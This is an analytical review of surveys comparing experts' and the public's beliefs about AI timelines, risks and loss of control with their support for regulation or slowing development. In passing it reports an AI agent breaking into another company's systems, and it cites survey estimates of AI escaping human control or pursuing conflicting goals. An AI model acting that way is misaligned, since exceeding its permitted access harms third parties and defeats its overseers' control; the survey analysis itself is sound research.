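Researchers' views on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits are a poor guide to their policy support. Only 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits, but more than 65% wanted to limit the use of publicly available text and images to train AI, by requiring explicit permission or allowing people to opt out. Two-thirds thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. So researchers can want constraints on AI companies without fearing that AI will escape control. One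 of Field's respondents expressed a version of this view, saying that catastrophic risk comes from slow harms to society, such as growing inequality, and that people wrongly attribute it to rogue AI.

Support for one kind of constraint also doesn't imply support for another. Most of the UCL respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source. The survey didn't define "open source", but under most definitions this preference conflicts with limits on who can obtain powerful models.

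### Expecting AGI and wanting it fast

About half of the UCL respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 40% of all respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to be in favour.

In the survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The first group also contained more people who wanted to hurry. These results fit the view that people who expect very powerful AI see more danger, but not that they therefore want to slow down.

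About 5% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment, so the group's preferences largely reflect those of the other 95%. Many of them may be looking forward to AGI. Tech Brew reports that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were more likely to think AI's benefits exceed its risks. The expert panel similarly forecast that rapid progress would bring both more danger and longer lives. Other researchers in the group may see little point in delaying something they think will happen anyway.

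Researchers who doubt that AGI is coming can have their own reasons to oppose faster development, such as a belief that companies are rushing out an unreliable product. Among those who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI and 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing AGI.

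Opponents of fast development therefore probably include both people who fear that AI will become too powerful and people who think it doesn't work well enough. The two groups' timelines would lie at opposite ends of the scale, so the correlation between timelines and views on pace could be close to zero even if timelines mattered a great deal to both.

The survey also didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so a researcher who expected it in 2027 and one who expected it in 2100 could both agree that it was inevitable. The result shows that expecting AGI at some point doesn't generally make researchers cautious, but it doesn't show whether those who expect it within a few years want to go more slowly than those who expect it in several decades.

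### Shorter timelines, similar priorities

Older surveys provide a rough test of whether researchers' priorities change when their timelines do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey by the research organisation AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and compares it with smaller surveys from 2016 and 2022. In these surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

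| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that its long-run impact is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers' timelines hardly changed, but support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points. Between 2022 and 2023, timelines shortened by 13 years, but support rose by only two points, which could easily be due to chance because only 263 people answered that question in 2022. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% over the same period. If timelines were the main influence on support for safety research, support should have risen more in the second period.

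These are averages for different groups of people, and much else happened in those years, including the release of ChatGPT. A change in the forecast from 2060 to 2047 may also be too small to matter to someone who considers both dates distant. A change from ten years away to three could have a larger effect.

The 2023 respondents were almost evenly split on the pace of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked them which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Of the respondents, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster", so 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the common objection that slowing down lets rivals pull ahead. The question didn't specify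 how the change would be achieved, so a person could prefer slower progress and still reject every available means of achieving it. The totals also don't show which beliefs go with which preference.

Of 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent considered less likely than not. But respondents took the broader problem of AI goals seriously. After reading Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. They didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems, perhaps because they expected it to become urgent only later. If so, a belief about AI goals might lead to action only in people who also have short timelines.

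### Does asking about extinction create the worry?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the way AI Impacts framed its survey. They say AI Impacts treats researchers as having privileged insight into the future and asks them for a probability of human extinction, and so learns little about their uncertainty or other concerns. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the extinction question on similar grounds.

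Grace and colleagues tried to limit framing effects by giving different wordings to random subsets of respondents. The median answers to three versions of the extinction question were 5% or 10%. In a separate question, all participants divided 100% probability among five possible long-run impacts, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the median for "extremely bad" was 5%. Respondents were also quite uncertain. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

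These checks show that the estimates don't depend on one particular sentence, but not that researchers would have brought up extinction unprompted. The UCL survey suggests that few would have mentioned it first. But the two surveys conflict less than the dispute implies. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Disinformation also came first in UCL's list of negative impacts. Many researchers seem to think that extinction is a real possibility and that misinformation is the more pressing problem.

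Framing had a much larger effect on timelines. Respondents who named the year in which high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating all occupations rather than all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Studies relating researchers' timelines to their policy views therefore need to ask everyone the same question, because mixing formats would add large differences unrelated to what people believe.

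### More than half for slowing or stopping

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This looks like a large shift in opinion from 2023, when 35% preferred slower progress.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Result |
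|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The rate of global AI progress that would make them most optimistic | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 39% faster |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible | 40% against, 29% in favour |
| Survey that Sandle reported, 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

The three results concern different things. Frontier development means work on the most capable models, which most researchers don't build, so they could support slowing it with little effect on their own work. The 2023 question covered AI progress as a whole and had no option to stop. Agreeing with the 2024 statement meant endorsing the fastest possible development, so someone who disagreed might still have been happy with the current pace.

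Differences in who answers could also produce a gap of this size. If 35% of researchers want slower progress and are twice as likely as other researchers to answer a survey about it, then 52% of respondents would support slower progress (0.70/(0.70 + 0.65)), without anyone changing their mind.

Surveyors can only partly check whether concern about AI risk affects who responds. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most groups of researchers, but people in the same group can still differ in how much they care about AI risk. Field separated academics, industry staff and safety researchers to address the same problem, but acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more willing to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues also expect some self-selection in their sample.

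Opinion may well have moved since 2023, but showing this would require answers to the same question from comparable samples in both years. Unease about the pace of AI had already spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners before the result that Sandle presents as a sign of that spread. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than a third of respondents preferred slower progress and 70% wanted more priority for safety research.

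### Among people who are already worried

Surveys of mostly unworried researchers may understate how much timelines matter to those who see a danger. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields answered questions before a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and their median date for a 50% chance of it was 2033.

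Leaders with shorter timelines tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 59. The narrow range of timelines may have weakened the correlation, since half the leaders gave dates between 2031 and 2036.

Timelines were more clearly connected with priorities. The leaders said whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to each of several dangers. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on AI systems taking over against people's wishes, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward less. Few other results link individuals' timelines to what they want done. This one fits the idea that timelines matter most among people who already agree that AI could be dangerous, because for them an earlier date means less time to prevent a disaster.

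The most popular cause was preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources to go toward it. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of beliefs and had then circulated essays promoting this cause. One of the organisers replied that a summit on existential risk will naturally attract people who worry about it, and that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays.

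How a community should divide its money and staff is a different question from what governments should require. The list of dangers and fields did not include slowing AI down, and one respondent said they would have added a pause as a separate category and given it "much more".

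## Policy and security specialists on whether governments can keep up

Nearly all foreign policy and security specialists doubt that governments are keeping up with AI, so this belief can explain little of their disagreement about policy. They would otherwise be a natural group for testing whether beliefs about how well institutions adapt explain policy positions, because they know governments better than most AI researchers do.

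### Agreement about governments, disagreement about AI

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses to CFR's survey, 237 of them complete. CFR recruited its own members and people from a network of foreign policy institutes between April and June 2026. Of those who gave their details, 84% worked in North America and 41% were 65 or older.

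Respondents rated the world of 2035 on two scales from 0 to 100. The capability scale ran from two or three actors able to build the most capable AI to dozens, and the governance scale ran from common international rules with enforcement to a separate framework in each major country. More than 80% expected governance to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Respondents were split on capability, with 46% expecting concentration and 54% expecting diffusion. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60.

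The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* offers an explanation for the split. One group probably expects progress to keep depending on huge amounts of computing power that few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make powerful AI cheap. This disagreement could matter for policy because limits are easier to enforce on three developers than on dozens.

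The CFR survey can't show whether beliefs predict support for policies, because none of its "policy questions" covered what respondents want. They covered what respondents expect, such as who will set global standards and which actor would drive a binding agreement (the most common answer was a deal between the United States and China). The published results show by age how many respondents expect capability to be concentrated (61% of those aged 35 to 49 and 32% of those 65 or older), but they don't relate one belief to another.

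Only 5% of respondents expected regulators, courts and civic bodies to keep pace with AI by 2035. The other 95% did not all say "lagging", because the question had a neutral option. More than 70% said a serious AI accident would make international governance more coherent. CFR calls an accident "the most likely trigger for change" in its takeaways, but respondents rated each event separately and did not choose the likeliest.

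Someone who thinks governance is failing may still have doubts about a treaty. In the survey, 43% of respondents said a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to nonproliferation.

### How much a shared belief can explain

Suppose 95% of a group think institutions won't keep pace, and half of the group support licences for powerful models. The belief would predict support best if all of the remaining 5% opposed licences. Support among the 95% would then be 50/95, or 53%, barely higher than in the whole group. The correlation would be 0.23, so the belief could account for at most about 5% of the variation in support.

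The belief could still be the main reason support is so high. If support among the 95% would fall from 53% to 20% once they were convinced that institutions were coping, most of the group's support would depend on the belief. A survey of this group alone can't test that. Researchers would need to change people's confidence in institutions experimentally, or compare this group with people who are already confident in them.

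Other groups do disagree about this. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues found the skeptics more optimistic than the concerned participants about how well society would respond to AI's dangers. Asking specialists how badly institutions are lagging would also help, since those who agree there is a lag may disagree about its size. CFR's answer options already allow for this, so a future survey could add a question about policy support and compare the two sets of answers.

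### Security specialists who want rules but differ on control

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, did ask about policy support. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 of the 350 people IST invited through professional networks and respondents' suggestions. Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked for the US government.

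The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has an interest in the results because it published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says its authors are solely responsible for the analysis. Self-selection may be a bigger problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue.

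Two of the strongest results come from an optional section on cybersecurity, which only 42 people completed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Of these, 85% wanted oversight before AI systems reach advanced cyber capabilities, and 93% (about 39 people) favoured some regulatory standard.

The press release describes 93% of respondents as favouring "mandatory regulations". *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology's web summary, gives a less clear-cut breakdown: 36% favoured a mix of federal and sector-specific rules, 31% sector-specific standards, and 26% mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. No single option had majority support.

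They also disagreed about whether operators could regain control of a rogue cyber AI. None of the respondents were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said it "depends entirely on implementation" (the published figures add up to 102%).

These figures show that people can want regulation without being pessimistic about control. If the same 42 people answered both questions, about 12 were somewhat confident and about three did not favour a standard. Even if all three were among the confident, about nine of those 12 wanted one. Doubts about control might explain which kind of standard people preferred, but IST did not publish a comparison of the two. It set out to describe the range of views rather than test how they relate.

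The main survey covered restrictions with very different levels of support.

| Position | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems | 89% |
| Ban autonomous military action | 70% |
| Ban autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| Ban lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| Ban the use of AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

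Hardly anyone disagrees about nuclear decisions, so the last two rows would make much better tests of which beliefs matter.

### Losing control without catastrophe

The median respondent to the main IST survey gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The press release misreports the 33% as the share of respondents who expected this to happen.

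Most respondents thought a catastrophe by 2050 was much less likely than a loss of control within ten years, even though the catastrophe had more time to happen. IST defined a catastrophe as AI causing at least 10 million deaths, and 60% of respondents put the chance of that below 5%. Respondents may have pictured AI systems that escape control but do limited damage. Their answers about loss of control are therefore a poor substitute for estimates of catastrophic risk.

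IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe respondents would accept in pursuit of American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% gave a risk estimate at or above their own limit. This is similar to comparing a risk estimate with a break-even probability, and it is one of the few comparisons in these surveys between two answers from the same person. Respondents differed widely on how much risk is acceptable, so two people could give the same risk estimate while one was above their limit and the other below. The 61% includes people whose estimate equaled their limit, and even those whose estimate exceeded it may not support any particular law.

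Respondents agreed that the government is slow but disagreed about what it should do. Asked for the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. In written answers, many said the government lacked the technical staff to check companies' claims. Some respondents wanted to concentrate on winning the competition with rivals, while others wanted to move resources into arms control, even at the expense of capability.

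IST stopped collecting answers on 15 July 2026. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili points out that this was just before an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems. Opinions about control may have changed since then.

### Governance failure and AI with its own goals

A Delphi study can compare the two explanations more directly. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and after each round they see the others' ratings and reasons and can revise their own. This removes some disagreement that comes from misunderstanding the question, but it may also remove some of the variation that researchers need to find predictors.

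Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. From a list of 24 risks, experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

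They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new protections specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The experts estimated that, under business as usual, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. They put the chance at about 14% for governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that don't keep pace with AI. Both figures are inferred from changes and ranges in the published text. The margins of error on similar ratings are about five points either way, so the difference is too small to justify ranking one risk above the other.

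The two ratings also come from partly different people, since 155 experts claimed expertise in governance failure and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, neither risk was among the five chosen most often. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%.

Weak oversight makes it easier for a company to release an AI system with dangerous goals, so the two risks are connected. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding their probabilities for this reason. An expert could worry mainly about AI goals and still think better institutions are the solution.

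With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' estimate for AI pursuing its own goals fell from 17% to 9%, so they expected fairly modest efforts to remove nearly half of the risk. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario brief, so each expert may have imagined different measures. They also didn't ask which measures anyone should adopt.

Saeri and colleagues came closest to measuring policy support with a question about responsibility. Experts typically rated the responsibility of governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI at 4 or 5 out of 5. But someone can hold governments responsible and still oppose a particular law. Saeri and colleagues report group results, not whether experts who feared governance failure also feared AI with its own goals, but other researchers could check this in the public data.

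### Party and support among local officials

The best person-level evidence comes from surveys of local elected officials in the US. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 officials in 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
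|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Party predicted officials' policy preferences much better than their expectations about AI. In regressions that controlled for gender, age, education and local characteristics, Republicans were significantly less supportive on 14 of 16 policy questions. The parties differed significantly on only two of 17 questions about AI's effects, with Republicans less optimistic about health and quality of life.

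The party gap was widest on universal basic income and higher corporate taxes, which Democrats and Republicans would disagree about even without AI. This suggests party affiliation partly reflects a general attitude to government, so studies of beliefs about AI need to account for it.

Hatz and colleagues also tested whether individual officials who supported regulation expected fewer benefits from AI, and found no significant link. The measure left out risks such as surveillance and international conflict, so support for regulation could still be linked to fear of AI. The result may also depend on how the researchers treated "don't know" answers. When they estimated those answers instead of counting them as neutral, 21 more relationships across the study became significant.

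Party makeup can't explain the rise in support for regulation, since the 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans than the 2022 one. A more general pessimism about AI might explain it. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, although their answers about specific effects hardly changed. Support for specific policies didn't change significantly either, so support grew more for regulation in general than for any particular rule. The gap between the parties narrowed from 32 points to 16, but the change was not statistically significant.

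The survey also included a measure of institutional adaptation, which was whether officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI. More than half did not, while about 30% did. Hatz and colleagues didn't include this answer in their regressions, so it is unclear whether officials who felt unprepared were more eager for regulation or more wary of it.

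## What goes with support for regulation among the public

Surveys of the public have far more respondents than surveys of experts, so they can test several predictors at once. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

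### Perceived risk, knowledge, trust and ideology

Lundgren and Tallberg used regression to find out who agreed most, controlling for country, gender, income and occupation as well as the traits in the table.

| Groups compared | Difference in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| See AI as a risk, versus as an opportunity | +0.63 | 0.49 to 0.78 |
| Neutral on risk, versus see AI as an opportunity | −0.21 | −0.35 to −0.07 |
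| Know more about AI, versus less | +0.26 | 0.16 to 0.35 |
| High trust in technology firms, versus low | +0.13 | −0.02 to 0.29 |
| High trust in government, versus low | +0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |
| Left-wing, versus centre | +0.09 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| Right-wing, versus centre | −0.04 | −0.18 to 0.09 |
| High education, versus low | +0.66 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Aged 65 or over, versus 18 to 34 | +0.60 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

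People who see AI as a risk are more in favour of regulation, by about two-fifths of a standard deviation. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly are slightly more in favour. Ideology makes no clear difference, but education and age predict support about as well as perceived risk does, so much of what predicts support has no obvious connection with beliefs about AI.

People in the middle of the risk scale support regulation least. Some of them may choose the midpoint of every scale, including the one about regulation. A simple correlation would understate the link between risk ratings and support, because it assumes that support rises steadily along the scale.

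People who trust technology firms seem to be slightly more in favour of regulation, but the evidence is borderline. The published table marks the link as statistically significant, while the text describes it as not significant. The text's description is correct for this regression, since the coefficient is only 1.7 times its standard error. The link does pass the usual threshold in a second regression, which predicts only whether a person scored 5 or higher. Among Americans, however, Bullock and colleagues found that trust in AI companies went with less support for slowing AI development or banning some kinds of AI, while trust in government went with more. Someone who trusts the companies can easily agree that AI "requires regulation", perhaps imagining light rules that the companies would welcome, but may not support a ban.

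The ideology result is also limited. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, rather than asking about party. They pooled seven countries, so opposite patterns in different countries could cancel out. Among American local officials, party strongly predicted policy views.

None of these predictors is a belief about AI goals, AI timelines or institutional adaptation. The risk question was whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society, so one person could answer "risk" because of job losses and another because of extinction. It also came shortly before the regulation question, and this order may have encouraged matching answers.

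The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. They also preferred rules written by governments and international rules, but only by about three points each.

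Respondents who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally had a stronger preference for safety. This is only an association, because the study randomised the proposals but not people's beliefs. A treaty to slow AI would need both the US and China, but averages across the seven countries hide how those two differ. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

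### Whether to have rules, and how strict they should be

A German study shows why it matters which regulatory question a survey asks. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a Bayesian network to analyse a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. In this kind of diagram, each point is a survey question, and an arrow between two points means that the answers to one help predict the answers to the other, even after accounting for other questions. A program searches for the arrows that best fit the data without making the network too complicated. Researchers can then fix one answer, such as "strongly agree", and calculate how likely each answer to every other question becomes.

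About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 94% among people who intended to vote for left-wing parties, 88% among right-wing voters and 84% among everyone else. It was 92% among those who had recently come across AI in the media and 82% among those who had not. The largest difference was between people who thought the EU's planned AI rules were not strict enough (93%) and those who thought they were too strict (73%).

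The network has no direct arrow from the fear that AI will become uncontrollable to support for legal requirements. The two are connected mainly through people's views of the EU rules. The last column of the table combines the published probabilities for both steps.

| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | EU rules not strict enough | EU rules too strict | Implied support for legal requirements |
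|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 47.8% | 8.8% | 90.7% |
| Somewhat agree | 27.9% | 10.9% | 90.1% |
| Somewhat disagree | 14.0% | 14.0% | 89.3% |
| Strongly disagree | 16.5% | 19.6% | 88.2% |

People who strongly fear losing control are almost three times as likely to find the EU rules too weak as those who strongly reject that fear. But they are only about 2.5 percentage points more likely to want any legal requirements, because nearly everybody wants some. A survey that asked only whether AI needs legal rules would therefore show almost no link between this fear and support for regulation. Answers about the EU rules are also limited, because 77% of respondents had not heard of them.

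Cremaschi and colleagues report that views of the EU rules explain 33% of the variance in support for legal requirements, but their published probabilities imply that these views explain only about 4.5% of the variance in people's yes-or-no answers. The 33% may be a share of the variance that the network can predict, so it is safer to use it only to rank the predictors.

Fear of uncontrollable AI is common, with 40% of respondents agreeing strongly and another 30% somewhat. Strong agreement was 64% among people who firmly rejected the claim that AI will make life easier, and 23% among those who firmly accepted it. It was also much more common among people who expected AI to spread misinformation. This suggests that agreement partly reflects a general dislike of AI, not just a belief about whether AI systems will have their own goals. Voting intention had almost no connection with the fear,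 although it predicted support for legal requirements.

The researchers also built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, and included those who said "both" in each. Voting intention was directly linked to support for legal requirements only in the risk group. Party may matter more once people believe there is a danger to regulate.

### Machines that feel and machines that want things

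People may also support regulation because they believe AI systems will have minds. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about whether AI systems will have subjective experience, meaning that they perceive and feel things, such as pleasure and pain, from their own point of view.

| | US public | AI researchers |
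|---|---|---|
| Median chance that an AI system had subjective experience in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Median chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Median chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate now | 66% | 41% |
| Developers should never build such systems | 41% | 17% |
| Such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than others | 59% | 46% |

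The public and the researchers did not differ significantly in their typical date for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, but the public was much more willing to restrict development. The public was also more doubtful that AI will ever have subjective experience, giving a median chance of 25% that it never will, compared with the researchers' 10%. Neither group favoured a government ban, but 66% of researchers opposed one, compared with 41% of the public.

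This comparison is between groups, and forecasts could still predict policy support within each group. Dreksler and colleagues didn't test that; their regressions used age, gender, religiosity, political outlook and use of AI tools as predictors, but not people's forecasts.

Members of the public who were more right-wing were less likely to want regulation now and more likely to want governments to do nothing. Those who were more religious were more supportive of both immediate regulation and bans. Frequent users of AI tools were more opposed to bans and more willing to see developers build AI with subjective experience. None of these traits significantly predicted the public's forecasts of when such AI will exist, which suggests that political outlook and religiosity don't affect policy views mainly by changing those forecasts.

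Among researchers, by contrast, those who were more religious were more likely to want governments to *encourage* the development of such systems, and political outlook had no reported link with policy views. These regressions were exploratory and involved many tests without a correction for chance findings. Each respondent also saw only half of the policy statements, so each result is based on fewer people than the total sample.

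An AI system could feel pain without trying to gain power, or pursue a harmful aim without feeling anything. The survey asked about subjective experience separately from "motivation and action", which meant having desires or preferences and acting on them. About 70% of researchers thought an AI system would probably be capable of motivation and action by 2034, compared with 49% of the public. Among researchers, 6% thought AI would never have this capacity, compared with 27% of the public.

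Both the public and the researchers were divided over whether sentience requires motivation, with about 54% of those asked in each group saying it does. A survey that asks only about "sentient AI" therefore can't show whether people are worried about a system's feelings or its aims. Expecting AI to have motivations is only part of a belief about AI goals, but it can't explain why the public wanted more rules than the researchers did, since the researchers were more likely to expect this.

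People may also want rules for different reasons. The statement about safeguards didn't specify whom they would protect. Someone could agree with it out of fear for people, fear that AI systems will suffer, or both. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these motives.

### Too fast, slow down or stop

By autumn 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five polls from that year.

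| Poll | What respondents said | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, mid-September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, late September | Companies should slow down or stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
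| AP-NORC, late September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, early October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

Fewer people want to stop AI development than want to slow it. In the CBS News poll, 43% wanted companies to slow down, 12% wanted them to stop and 37% preferred the current pace. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping. Stopping probably drew more support in the Quinnipiac poll because the question described a stop that covered only powerful systems and lasted only until their safety was evaluated. Support for a "pause" in one survey and a "ban" in another may therefore differ a lot even if opinion hasn't changed.

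The view that AI is developing too fast is also a judgement about the world, not a policy preference. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, while 41% in the CBS News poll wanted companies to slow down or stop. The two samples differ, but someone could think AI is developing too fast and still not want companies to slow down, for fear that China would take the lead.

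According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is close to a belief about AI goals. A majority in the same poll wanted to slow or stop AI development, but these totals don't show whether the same people held both views.

Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The shares were similar among Democrats and Republicans, so views on control can't explain why the parties disagree about the pace of AI development. The parties differed more on how much priority to give to competition with other countries and to environmental harm, and these differences may better explain the disagreement. Neither party had much of an advantage on AI, with 23% trusting the Democrats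 more to handle it, 21% trusting the Republicans more and 39% trusting neither.

High support in a poll also doesn't mean that people care much about the issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that people rank AI low among public concerns, despite broad support for strong rules. Someone who tells a pollster that companies should slow down may never think about AI when voting.

### Trying to change people's minds

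If beliefs cause policy views, changing the beliefs should change the views. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about his co-written book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a 13-minute talk, he spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Questions from the audience followed. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event.

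| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Average estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

A third of the attendees raised their risk estimates, 7% lowered them and the rest stayed in the same range. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Familiarity with the arguments was not significantly related to risk estimates beforehand, but afterwards the less familiar attendees gave higher estimates.

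This is weak evidence about cause. There was no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered the first survey, and 40 of those didn't answer the second. Some of those 40 may have found the event unconvincing. The audience was already unusually worried, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose arguments were being tested.

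The event is even weaker evidence about policy. People can agree that extinction risk should be a global priority without supporting a licence requirement or a slowdown, and 93% already agreed. Strong agreement rose along with risk estimates, but Kestin and Soares don't report whether the people who raised their estimates also came to agree more strongly.

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 100 people spent an average of three minutes with material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern and 80% reported more support for federal regulation, including 32% who were "much more supportive". These figures appear to be people's own reports of how their views had changed. Someone who wants to be helpful, or who guesses what the researcher hopes to find, may say yes to both questions. The similar totals therefore don't show that greater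 concern led to greater support.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised online experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained their greater worry. These findings don't show whether support for any policy changed. In Field's much smaller experiment with AI experts, an alarming text had about the same effect as a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk.

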